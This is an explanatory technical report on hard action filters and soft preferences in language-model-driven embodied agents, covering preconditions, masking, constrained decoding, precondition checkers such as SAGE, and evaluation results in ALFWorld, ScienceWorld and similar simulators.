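# Hard action filters and soft preferences in embodied agents driven by language models

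## What makes an action invalid, and what are hard filters and soft preferences?

An embodied agent is a program that acts in a physical or simulated world by moving between rooms, picking things up, opening doors and operating appliances. In many recent systems, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on text, chooses the actions. It can read an instruction like "heat a mug and put it on the shelf" and write out plausible next steps, but these often fail. For example, the model may write "put the mug in the microwave" while the microwave door is shut, which neither a simulator nor a robot can carry out.

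A soft preference makes a bad action less likely, for instance through a written rule in the prompt. A hard filter is a deterministic check that blocks any action that an explicit rule forbids, however strongly the model prefers it. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, calling their rule checker "a hard symbolic filter rather than a soft preference signal".

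### The agent loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation, often a few sentences of text, along with the task and a record of earlier steps, and its language model proposes an action. The environment executes or refuses the action and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The interface can be quite narrow. The household prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the model ten skills, including "go to", "take", "put", "open" and "heat", and requires it to return a single skill after the word "Action:". Some systems write a whole plan before executing any of it, but the environment still receives the actions one at a time.

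The agent can't see much of that world, so researchers usually model the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The world has a true state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ changes it according to a transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state through $\Omega(o_t \mid s_t)$. The agent therefore has to choose each action based on the history $h_t$ of its observations and actions. In the text version of the household simulator in *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an observation covers the result of the last action and the agent's present location, so the agent finds out that the microwave is closed when it gets there. In the simulated laboratory in *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the agent has to open a closed cupboard to see what is inside.

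A filter has the same limited view, so it reads a symbolic state, an explicit list of facts about the world that may differ from the real one. Wen and colleagues build theirs from the interaction history alone. For ALFWorld, they start with the locations in the first observation and mark unexplored containers. They add objects as the environment reveals them and update an object's location after each successful "take" or "put". The list becomes outdated if something changes unobserved, such as when a person shuts the microwave while the robot is across the room. To guard against this, *ETA* (2026) requires the system to execute one world-changing action at a time and obtain a fresh observation before the next action that depends on the state. The system stops after repeated observation failures. This rule is easy to satisfy in a simulator that exposes its true state, but a physical robot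 often needs sensors, checker models or human judgement to establish that the mug is inside the microwave.

### Preconditions and effects

A precondition is a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out an action. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false. Describing actions by their preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, and much current work uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) to do it. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), a human expert writes these descriptions by hand, first listing the predicates that can describe objects, places and the agent, then giving each action a name, arguments, preconditions and effects.

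Suppose the agent stands in front of a closed microwave, holding a mug. The symbolic state contains the facts holding(mug), at(agent, microwave), openable(microwave) and closed(microwave).

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| put(mug, microwave) | holding(mug); at(agent, microwave); open(microwave) | in(mug, microwave) becomes true; holding(mug) becomes false |
| open(microwave) | at(agent, microwave); openable(microwave); closed(microwave) | open(microwave) becomes true; closed(microwave) becomes false |

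The agent cannot put the mug in the microwave because open(microwave) is missing from the state. It can open the door, which adds that fact to the state. Shridhar and colleagues use a similar example to explain the engine behind ALFWorld, but their mug starts inside the microwave.

Other systems encode the action slightly differently. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tracks only five state fields (arrived, found, holding, opened, on) and requires a container to be in "opened" before the agent puts anything into it. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, requires the agent to hold the object and the container to be open and within reach. In the PDDL files of *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), opening a container also makes everything inside it reachable, so one action can satisfy the preconditions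 of several later ones.

These small differences matter in practice. In ViPlan, the agent must have an empty hand to open a container. ALFWorld has no such requirement. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an ALFWorld agent takes an egg from the fridge, carries it to the microwave, opens the door and puts the egg in. Under ViPlan's rules, the agent would have to set the egg down before opening the door. Applying ViPlan's empty-hand rule in ALFWorld would therefore make the filter reject valid actions (false blocks), while applying ALFWorld's looser rule in ViPlan would make it allow invalid ones (missed blocks).

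### Four faults that look alike

People use "invalid", "infeasible" and "unsafe" loosely, and the words cover at least four different faults.

The simplest kind of invalid action is one that the environment refuses. Wen and colleagues count an action as invalid only if the environment will not execute it or does not recognise it in the current state. They identify these actions by the environment's reply, which is "Nothing happens." in ALFWorld, "Invalid action!" in the online-shopping simulator WebShop, and any message that begins "Could not" in the crafting game TextCraft. *RewardFlow* (2026) separates text that does not parse as an action from actions that parse but are inadmissible in the current state. The reasons for refusal listed in *E2CL* (2024) include a target shut inside a closed structure, full hands, too great a distance, an object that does not exist, and a door that is already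 open. *CAPE* (2022) grades such errors by how hard they are to repair. A closed container gets a difficulty of 2, because one "open" action fixes it, while an object inside another closed object gets a 4, because the agent must first work out which object to open.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, turn the diagnosis into a procedure:

1. If the object does not permit the action at all, as with opening a shelf, the fault is an affordance error.
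2. If the intended effect already holds, as with switching on a lamp that is on, it is an additional step.
3. If all preconditions hold, there is no error.
4. If a precondition fails and has never held during the episode, it is a missing step.
5. If the precondition held earlier and has since lapsed, it is a wrong order.

The agent that never opened the microwave made a missing-step error. If it had opened the door but closed it again before putting the mug in, the error would have been wrong order. In their tests of 18 language models of that period, missing-step and additional-step errors were more common than wrong-order or affordance errors.

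An action can also be possible but out of order. Li and colleagues use "wrong order" for actions that the environment rejects, but an environment may also accept an out-of-order action. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MetaAct*. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must "focus on" a thermometer before it focuses on the object under test. The simulator accepts the commands in either order, but the wrong order can end the episode at once and fail the task. This rule comes from the task and can't be inferred from physical facts about thermometers. A rejected action normally uses up only one step, although Shridhar and colleagues observe that a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat a failed action because it brings no useful feedback.

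A third fault is an action that is possible but unsafe, such as running the microwave with a metal spoon in the mug. All its preconditions hold, and a simulator that does not model sparks will execute it. Bui and colleagues call their filter a safety monitor and the actions it blocks "unsafe", but it only checks preconditions. The label is partly justified, since a real arm that reaches for a potato in a closed fridge may hit the door. But it is too broad, because the filter would stop that reach and still allow the microwave to run with the spoon inside.

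Last, an action can be valid but useless. Carrying the mug to the sofa and back, for example, breaks no rule but achieves nothing. Wen and colleagues deliberately don't count such actions as invalid, and instead capture their effects through longer episodes and missed goals. ALFWorld doesn't fully separate the two, because it returns "Nothing happens" both when an action fails and when it changes nothing. In an example in *RewardFlow*, an agent that has just gone to cabinet 1 goes to cabinet 1 again, and the second command counts as invalid. Some of the actions that ALFWorld studies report as invalid are therefore harmless repetition.

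The rest of this report focuses mainly on refused and out-of-order actions. Safety in the wider sense requires rules about harm, and usefulness depends largely on planning.

### The two definitions

Let $p(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the model gives to action $a$ after history $h$. A hard filter assigns each action a value $G(h,a)$ of 0 or 1, multiplies the model's probability by it, and renormalises, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities again add up to one:

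$$p_{\text{hard}}(a \mid h) = \frac{G(h,a)\,p(a \mid h)}{\sum_b G(h,b)\,p(b \mid h)}, \qquad G(h,a) \in \{0,1\}.$$

A soft preference does the same with a positive weight:

$$p_{\text{soft}}(a \mid h) = \frac{w(h,a)\,p(a \mid h)}{\sum_b w(h,b)\,p(b \mid h)}, \qquad w(h,a) > 0.$$

Zhao and colleagues define the admissible set as the actions with $G(h,a)=1$. They write that "text changes preference, whereas the constraint changes admissibility."

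In a hypothetical example, the agent is in front of the closed microwave, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to putting the mug in, 0.3 to opening the door and 0.1 to walking to the fridge. A hard filter sets the probability of putting the mug in to zero, and renormalizing raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. A strong soft preference might instead multiply the original 0.6 by one tenth. After renormalizing, the probabilities are about 0.13 for putting the mug in, 0.65 for opening the door and 0.22 for walking to the fridge. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities and faces this situation ten times still has about a 75% chance of trying to put the mug through the closed door at least once. With the filter, it never tries this, provided the symbolic state records the door as closed.

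The filter also keeps the model's three-to-one odds between the door and the fridge, because it removes one bad option and does not rank the rest.

The weight $w$ is an idealisation of anything that shifts the odds without ruling out an action, such as a written rule, a lesson from an earlier failure, a learned score for whether a robot can perform a skill, or a penalty during training. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't set $w$ directly, though one could recover it by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the sentence. Many experiments, including those of Wen and colleagues, run the model at temperature 0, where it in effect takes its most probable continuation instead of sampling. In a given situation, a preference then either changes the agent's choice every time or never does. With a weight of 0.1, the agent opens the door, but with a weight of 0.6, putting the mug in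 still has the higher score (0.36 against 0.3), and the agent makes the same mistake every time.

A designer can apply $G$ before the model selects an action (action masking), at each token as the model writes (constrained decoding), or after the model proposes an action. In the last case, the filter usually returns an error message, which acts as a soft preference on the next attempt. If every action the model might propose has $G=0$, the denominator in the filter's formula is zero and the result is undefined, so the designer needs a fallback that specifies what the agent does when every attempt is blocked.

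### Test environments and measures

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulators. *AI2-THOR* (2017) offers 120 near photo-realistic rooms where a program can move around, handle objects and change their state. ALFWorld pairs household tasks in AI2-THOR with an equivalent text game. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and 134 test tasks in rooms not used in training. ScienceWorld has 30 elementary-science tasks across ten locations. Its 25 actions can be combined with its objects in about 200,000 ways at each step, but only a small share of these combinations are meaningful.

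VirtualHome represents household activities as programs of simple steps and animates them in simulated homes. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) collected the programs from online workers and found that people leave out obvious steps, such as picking up the remote control to watch television. Even when the instructions asked for every step, raters judged only 64 per cent of the sampled programs complete. Language models learn from text written by people with the same habits, which may partly explain why missing steps are so common.

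TextCraft is a text game modelled on Minecraft. The agent must gather or make the ingredients for an item before it can craft it. In WebShop, an agent searches for and buys products on a simulated shopping site. WebShop is not embodied, but it serves as a comparison because its actions also have preconditions. The agent can click only on what the current page shows.

Three measures are common. The invalid action rate is the share of executed actions that the environment refuses. Executability is the share of actions or plans that run without refusal, whether or not they reach the goal. The task success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Some authors, such as Bui and colleagues, report executability as the share of steps that the simulator accepts, while others, such as Li and colleagues, report it as the share of complete action sequences that run. These two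 figures can differ widely. If each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of running, a twelve-step plan runs without a refusal only about 54 per cent of the time.

An action sequence can also run without reaching its goal. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write action sequences for VirtualHome, 81.3 per cent of them ran and 71.5 per cent reached the goal. The invalid action rate also misses out-of-order actions that the environment accepts, so Zhao and colleagues measure the share of episodes with at least one rule violation. For an agent that errs only once per episode, this share can be far higher than the invalid action rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Sample size limits the precision of all these measures. Zhao and colleagues ran 60 ScienceWorld episodes per method, so a single episode moves the success rate by 1.7 percentage points.

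## How do soft preferences steer an agent?

The simplest way to discourage an agent from putting a mug into a closed microwave is to tell it to open the door first. This instruction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it changes the probability of every action the model might write next. Nothing outside the model checks whether the action follows the instruction. Other soft methods score the model's proposed actions or adjust its weights in training.

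### Rules and lessons in the prompt

Some prompts phrase the rules as orders. In *Gradient Coupling* (2025), the ALFWorld agent's prompt includes a set of suggestions and an instruction to "strictly follow the guidelines below". The word "strictly" may make compliance more likely, but the model can still output a forbidden action, and the environment will still receive it. Only experiments that keep a rule fixed and vary its enforcement can show how much this lack of enforcement matters.

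The agent can also write the guidelines itself. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model attempted a task and an evaluator judged the attempt. After a failure, a language model read the record and wrote a short lesson about what went wrong. The agent then retried the task with the lesson in its prompt. In ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple heuristic that triggered a lesson when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or when it used more than 30 actions. The prompt held only the last three lessons, and the model's weights never changed.

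Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. An agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The lessons removed almost all cases of one common error, in which the agent believed it was holding an object that it had never picked up. But a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the total measures how well the agent recovers from mistakes, not how often its actions are valid the first time. The agent also learns each lesson only after making a mistake. A simulator can reset the room, but a robot can't undo breaking a mug. Shinn and colleagues list the lack of a "formal guarantee for success" among the method's drawbacks.

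Later systems treat old lessons more cautiously. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026), the model identifies the earliest action that went wrong, and the agent retries from there. The prompt includes an instruction to use earlier reflections as guidance but reassess the current state. *EDGE* (2026) retrieves lessons from earlier episodes and adds a warning that they may be outdated. Such caution is sensible because a lesson about where the mugs are is useless in another kitchen, but it also makes the model more likely to ignore a correct lesson.

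### Learned affordance scores

An affordance score estimates whether a robot can carry out an action in its present situation. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used such scores in SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot at Google. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For each skill $\pi$ with description $\ell_\pi$, the language model gave the probability $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$ that the skill was the right next step for instruction $i$. A second network gave the probability $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$ that the robot would complete the skill from state $s$. SayCan ran the skill with the highest product:

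$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

The second network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so its expected reward is a probability of success. This probability plays the role of the weight $w$ in a soft preference. It can be very small and still fail to stop an infeasible action, as in this hypothetical case at the closed microwave:

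| Action | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the microwave | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Open the microwave | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.027 |

The affordance score is 18 times as high for opening the door as for putting the mug in, but the language score is 30 times as high for putting the mug in, so the robot reaches for the closed door with the mug. The robot would open the door instead only if the affordance score for putting the mug in dropped below 0.03.

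The affordance scores still helped a lot. Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and human raters judged 84 per cent of its plans correct, against 67 per cent when it used the language scores alone. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that tested whether it could account for the current state of the robot and its surroundings. It planned 7 of these correctly with affordance scores and 2 without. Most of the remaining failures on those 11 occurred because the affordance network misjudged what was possible. SayCan's one hard limit is that the language model can only choose from the skill list, so it can't propose calling a cleaner, though it can still choose a listed skill at the wrong moment.

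### Scoring candidate actions

*Discriminator-Guided Embodied Planning for LLM Agent* (Qian, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduced DGAP, which trains a small language model as a discriminator to score, from 0 to 10, how closely a proposed action matches what an expert would do. The discriminator's input is the task, up to ten previous actions and the proposed action. In its training data, expert actions score 10 and deliberately mismatched actions score 0. Most of the other actions come from a model trained to imitate the expert, and they are scored by their similarity to a reference action. When the agent runs, its prompt includes its past actions with their scores and an instruction to keep the scores high. If a new proposal scores below a threshold (5 in ScienceWorld, 6 in VirtualHome), the agent has to propose again.

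Qian and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour in idealised form as

$$\pi_{\text{DGAP}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(R(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

where $R$ is the discriminator's score, summed over the remaining steps, and $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. An exponential is never zero, so this is a soft preference. If $\beta$ is 2, for example, an action with a total score of 2 loses a factor of about 55 relative to one with a score of 10.

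The threshold makes DGAP stricter in practice than this formula, since it rejects some proposals for not looking like expert behaviour. But an invalid action can look very much like expert behaviour. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ScienceWorld genetics task, where the agent has to let its plants flower before it opens a beehive to pollinate them. The discriminator scored opening the hive at 0.90 out of 1 while the plants had no flowers. Experts do open the hive in this task, only later. With GPT-4 in VirtualHome, DGAP's executability was 93 per cent on familiar kinds of task, but 72 per cent in new scenes and 74 per cent on new tasks.

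Part of the problem is that a single score combines whether an action is possible with whether it is a good idea. *DDCG* uses two critics, one for feasibility and one for quality, so that the feedback shows whether the planner chose an impossible action or a poor one.

In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) sample several candidate actions and have a second model, the verifier, reason about whether each one is correct. They repeat the check for each action, average the answers and execute the action with the highest average. To train the verifier, they had a language model insert realistic mistakes, including unmet preconditions, into successful episodes. Average success rose from 65 to 71 per cent on LangR and from 44 to 49 per cent on EB-ALFRED, two sets of simulated household tasks. Using an off-the-shelf model as the verifier brought no improvement.

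This method always executes the best candidate, so the agent will take an invalid action if every candidate is invalid. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) builds the same policy into its prompt. A language model assigns each candidate a cost from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes the instruction "Do not reject, filter, rewrite, or replace any action."

### Penalties during training

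In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded actions. A designer can subtract from the reward for each invalid action. In ALFWorld, *GTR* (2025) gives 50 points for reaching the goal, 1 for a subgoal and −1 for an illegal action. *VETTA* (2026) gives 10 points for success and subtracts 0.1 for each invalid action, so an agent that reaches the goal after 20 invalid actions still earns 8 points.

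The environment also has to reveal which actions failed. ALFWorld does this with the message "Nothing happens." In the version of WebShop that *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes, however, clicking on something that isn't there returns the same page. The training program therefore doesn't count the click as invalid, and penalises it only indirectly, for producing a page the agent has already seen.

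*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalties with action masking in a simple strategy game. The agent had to gather resources, and each command named a unit by its square on the map. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35 per cent on a 24×24 map. The mask removed invalid choices of unit and attack target, but the agent could still get other parts of a command wrong. The table gives the average reward per episode, where 40 amounts to solving the task.

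| Map | Best result with penalties of 0 to −1 | Mask | Mask in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Most agents trained with a negative penalty learned to avoid invalid actions but gathered almost nothing. On a large map, nearly every experiment loses the agent points and very few lead to a reward, so it can do best in the short run by issuing valid but idle commands. Huang and Ontañón found that the largest penalty, −1, discouraged exploration and gave consistently the worst results. An agent with a mask avoids this search because it only ever tries units it can command.

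As the last column shows, a drawback of masking is that the agent gets no practice during training at avoiding the actions the mask removes. When Huang and Ontañón took the mask away on the 24×24 map, the agent chose an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps.

These networks started with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model has already learned that doors open. Penalties may therefore work much better for language models. In *PGPO* (2026), which trains with such a penalty, only 0.33 per cent of actions in the ALFWorld training data were invalid, and 0.04 per cent in the last 30 training steps. For WebShop, the figures were 1.69 and 0.13 per cent. These figures don't show how much the penalty contributed, and a model that rarely errs may not need one. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study outside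 robotics, removing the penalty for invalid output made no significant difference to a Llama model that rarely produced any, but lowered a Qwen model's score for correct syntax from 0.89 to 0.75.

### Lists of allowed actions in the prompt

A prompt can also list the actions that the agent may take. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this verbalized action masking and tests it on chess. The model reads the position, the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, and has to answer with an allowed move. A program checks the answer, and if the move isn't on the list, the attempt ends with a fixed penalty.

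Despite the name, this is a soft preference, because Zhang and colleagues leave the model's token probabilities alone, so the model can still write a forbidden move. They point out that a finite penalty only discourages such moves. The best policy gives them zero probability only in the limit as the penalty grows to infinity.

The training method uses the list of legal moves mainly to make the model explore. If the model hasn't found the best move after several tries, the method deletes the valid moves it has already tried from the list and prompts the model again. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more puzzles than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the deletions. Both models saw the legal moves, so we can learn little from the comparison about what the list itself contributes.

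Prompts for ALFWorld agents often list the admissible actions too, and those in *EDGE* and *Gradient Coupling* do so at each step. If the list is correct, a system can also block any action that isn't on it, so these systems are very close to having a hard filter. Producing the list is difficult on a physical robot, where the symbolic state may be wrong.

### How small risks add up

If each action has a probability $p$ of being invalid, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one invalid action in $n$ steps is

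$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A 5 per cent risk per step compounds to about 79 per cent over 30 steps, the maximum length of an EB-ALFRED episode according to *RoboAgent* (2026). A soft preference that halves the risk per step to 2.5 per cent still leaves a 53 per cent risk over the episode, and one that cuts it tenfold leaves 14 per cent. Keeping the episode risk below 5 per cent requires a risk per step of about 0.17 per cent or less. The late-training rate in *PGPO*, 0.04 per cent per step, would give about 1.2 per cent over the episode.

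Real errors aren't independent, because an agent that misreads a situation often repeats its mistake. Errors therefore cluster in some episodes. At the same average error rate, fewer episodes contain an error than the formula gives, but those episodes have more errors each. EB-ALFRED ends an episode after ten invalid actions. An agent that made errors independently 5 per cent of the time would almost never reach that limit, but one stuck in a loop easily could.

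How much this matters depends on the consequences of an error. In ScienceWorld, a single wrong "focus on" command can fail the task, so even a 14 per cent chance of such an error per episode is a serious problem.

### When the instruction leaves out the obstacle

A rule in the prompt only helps if the model notices that it applies. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models in text-based environments where the obstacle is often a fact the instruction doesn't mention. For instance, an agent told to clear a workbench may find a mug it can lift, a 50 kg cable spool it can't, and a coffee stain that needs a cloth. Weaker models tried to lift the spool alone, tried again after an explicit error message, and then declared the task finished.

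The stronger models succeeded on 85 to 96 per cent of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action. The headline drop, to 29 to 53 per cent when feasibility depended on unmentioned facts, comes from the hardest category, which combines finding tools, judging one's own limits and working with a partner. The larger models succeeded on 56 to 90 per cent of tasks that mainly required noticing that a tool was missing, and on 63 to 93 per cent of those that required noticing that an object was too heavy for one agent. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 95 per cent on direct commands, about 90 per cent on each of these two categories and 53 per cent on the hardest. These are task success rates, so they also reflect failures unrelated to invalid actions.

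When Wang and colleagues put the complete state of the environment in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate rose from 56 to 84 per cent on tool tasks, since it no longer had to search for the tool, but fell from 65 to 43 per cent on tasks where it had to realise that it needed a partner. They think the irrelevant details distracted it from the one that mattered. A filter with a rule about weight would compare the spool's 50 kg with the agent's limit however many other facts were listed. Fine-tuning a small model on successful examples raised its success on direct commands from 0.6 to 76 per cent, but on the partner tasks only from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent.

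### The case for soft methods

Even so, there are good reasons to use soft preferences, the most practical being that nobody has to write out preconditions and effects. Reflexion needs only a record of failure, and DGAP used 10 to 30 expert demonstrations per ScienceWorld task. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan by supplying the skills, their value functions and an example in the prompt. The system then planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them because its movements failed. Someone still has to collect the demonstrations or train the value functions, but they don't have to anticipate every case.

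Many constraints also aren't yes-or-no. A robot might grasp a wet glass six times out of ten, and "don't put fragile things near the edge" has no exact boundary. A filter needs a cut-off, whereas a score can make a risky action less attractive but leave it available if nothing better exists. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses scores to handle facts the agent can't see. Its evaluator rates how likely each possible scenario is, along with the benefits and drawbacks of acting on it. An agent unsure which cupboard holds the mug can then weigh a likely cupboard across the room against a less likely one nearby.

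Finally, the model can override a soft preference that is wrong. Suppose a designer copies ViPlan's empty-hand rule for opening containers into the prompt of an ALFWorld agent. The agent may waste a few steps putting things down, but if it ever opens a fridge while holding an egg, it can write itself a note that this worked and stop following the rule. A hard filter with the same rule would block that first attempt, so the agent would never see evidence that the rule is wrong.

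## How does a hard filter check and block an action?

A filter can act at three points in the agent loop. It can remove actions from a list before the model chooses, restrict the tokens that the model can write, or check a finished proposal before the environment receives it. The rule that a container must be open before anything goes into it can be enforced at any of these points. The designer's choice depends mostly on whether a program can list every action and how much control the designer has over the model's text generation.

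### Masking a list of candidates

If a program can list every possible action, it can delete the illegal ones and have the model choose from the rest. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) does this for a group of robot arms. At each step, a program lists an arm's legal actions, which are staying still and putting any object within reach in any place within reach where the task allows that object to go. The arm's language model then scores each action by how probable its wording is, and the arm executes the highest-scoring one. The model never writes free text, so it can't produce an illegal action. Staying still is always legal, so the list is never empty.

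*PRISM* (2026), a system for simulated homes, restricts the objects that an action can target. An object has to be in a room the agent can get to, appear in the list of currently visible objects, and be of a type that suits the action, so the agent can "open" only doors and containers. This stops the model from inventing objects. But none of the three checks covers whether a container is open, so on their own they would still let the agent put a mug into a closed microwave.

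Scoring every candidate takes little compute for an arm with a few objects in reach. It is much less practical in ScienceWorld, where even the list of admissible actions may be long. Masking also doesn't tell the model why an action is unavailable. When the microwave is closed, the list contains "open the microwave" but not "put the mug in the microwave", and the model has to infer that the first action makes the second possible.

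### Restricting tokens as the model writes

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before picking the next one. Constrained decoding sets some of these probabilities to zero so that the model can only write an admissible action.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to plan household tasks. First, a model that reads images and text explores the home and collects the facts the task depends on, such as which cupboard holds the mug. These facts form the initial symbolic state. A language model then writes a whole plan from that state without looking at any more images. As it writes, a program tracks how each planned action would change the state. The agent then executes the plan.

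Four equations define the method. The first finds the actions that are possible in state $s$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \{a \mid \operatorname{pre}(a) \subseteq s\}.$$

The PDDL file $\mathcal{D}$ lists the set of preconditions $\operatorname{pre}(a)$ for each action $a$. An action qualifies if the state contains all of its preconditions. When the agent is at the closed microwave, "open microwave" qualifies but "put mug microwave" doesn't.

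The second equation updates the state after an action:

$$T_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a) = (s \setminus \operatorname{del}(a)) \cup \operatorname{add}(a).$$

It removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the facts that it makes true.

The third equation turns the list of possible actions into a list of allowed tokens:

$$C(s,u) = \{\,v : uv \text{ begins some action in } \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{D}}(s)\,\}.$$

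$u$ is the part of the current action that the model has already written, and $v$ is a candidate for the next token. The model may write $v$ only if $u$ followed by $v$ is the beginning of a possible action.

The last equation applies this list to the model's probabilities:

$$p_{\text{hard}}(v \mid s,u) = \frac{G(s,u,v)\,p(v \mid u)}{\sum_{w} G(s,u,w)\,p(w \mid u)}.$$

This is the hard-filter formula again, with tokens instead of whole actions. Here $p(v \mid u)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, given its prompt and the text so far, and $G$ is 1 if the token is in $C(s,u)$ and 0 otherwise.

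Suppose each word is one token and only two actions are possible at the closed microwave, "open microwave" and "goto fridge". The model has to begin with "open" or "goto", and the filter sets the probability of "put" to zero, even if the model originally gave it 0.6. After "open", the only allowed token is "microwave". When the action is complete, the program updates the state and recalculates the allowed tokens, and "put mug microwave" is now possible. By contrast, an ordinary grammar, such as one that forces a model to write correctly formatted data, would accept "put mug microwave" in every state or in none.

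The filter only ensures that each action is possible, so an agent could keep opening and closing a microwave door without violating a precondition. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore add a tree search, which tries many continuations made of allowed tokens and uses standard planning formulas to estimate how far each one is from the goal.

Constrained decoding requires the designer to control how the model picks its tokens. Albinhassan and colleagues could do this easily because they ran open-weight Qwen models on their own hardware. With a commercial model accessed through an interface, a designer can use only the restrictions that the provider offers. Masking token by token can also skew the relative probabilities of the admissible actions, because the model picks a first word before the mask has ruled out all the inadmissible endings.

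### Checking a finished proposal

A filter that checks finished proposals needs only the text of the proposed action, so it works with any model. *LabGuard* (2026) uses one to enforce written laboratory rules. If the robot's controller proposes a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, a monitor blocks it before the robot moves. The robot could make the transfer, but the rule forbids it to prevent harm, since the two chemicals together release chlorine gas.

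SAGE checks feasibility, and its gate is simple enough to follow step by step. The gate consists of about 250 lines of Python and never calls a language model. Its symbolic state has five fields. "Arrived" holds the place the agent has moved to, "found" the object it has located, "holding" the object in its hand, and "opened" the containers it has opened. The fifth, "on", goes with switching appliances on and off. Bui and colleagues give these as the most common rules:

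| Action | What the symbolic state must show |
|---|---|
| Pick | "found" is not empty and "holding" is empty |
| Place at r | "holding" is not empty and "arrived" is r |
| Open, Close, TurnOn, TurnOff | "found" is the object in question |
| PutIn container c | c is in "opened" |

To check a plan, the gate runs a loop called "simulate":

1. Start from the initial symbolic state, with no violations recorded.
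2. Check the next action's preconditions against the state.
3. If one fails, record the step number, the action and the reason, and stop.
4. If they all hold, apply the action's effects to the state and return to step 2.
5. At the end, return the verdict, any violation and the final state.

Each reason for blocking an action comes from a fixed set. For example, NoFindBeforePick means the agent tried to pick something up before locating it, and PlaceWrongLocation means it tried to put something down in a place it hadn't gone to. A small function then turns the reason into a short text for the model.

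Suppose the task is to put a mug in the microwave, and the model proposes a plan with four steps. If each action has the effect that its name suggests, the loop runs as follows:

| Step | Check | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find mug | Passes | "found" becomes mug |
| 2. Pick mug | Passes, because "found" is not empty and "holding" is | "holding" becomes mug |
| 3. MoveTo microwave | Passes | "arrived" becomes microwave |
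| 4. PutIn microwave | Fails, because the microwave is not in "opened" | None, and the loop stops |

The message to the model would be something like "Step 4, PutIn microwave: the microwave has not been opened." The obvious correction is to insert "Open microwave" before the last step. But the rule for Open requires "found" to be the microwave, and "found" is still the mug, so the gate would reject this second plan too. A third version passes:

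1. Find mug
2. Pick mug
3. MoveTo microwave
4. Find microwave
5. Open microwave
6. PutIn microwave

The model needed two corrections for what looks like a single mistake, partly because the loop stops at the first violation and reports only that one. SAGE limits the number of revisions, and Bui and colleagues allow no more revisions than the plan has sub-goals, so a repair that takes two can use up much of the limit.

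The symbolic state can differ from the real kitchen because SAGE begins planning with all five fields empty. If someone left the microwave open before the task began, the gate would still treat it as closed and reject "PutIn microwave" until the plan included an Open step.

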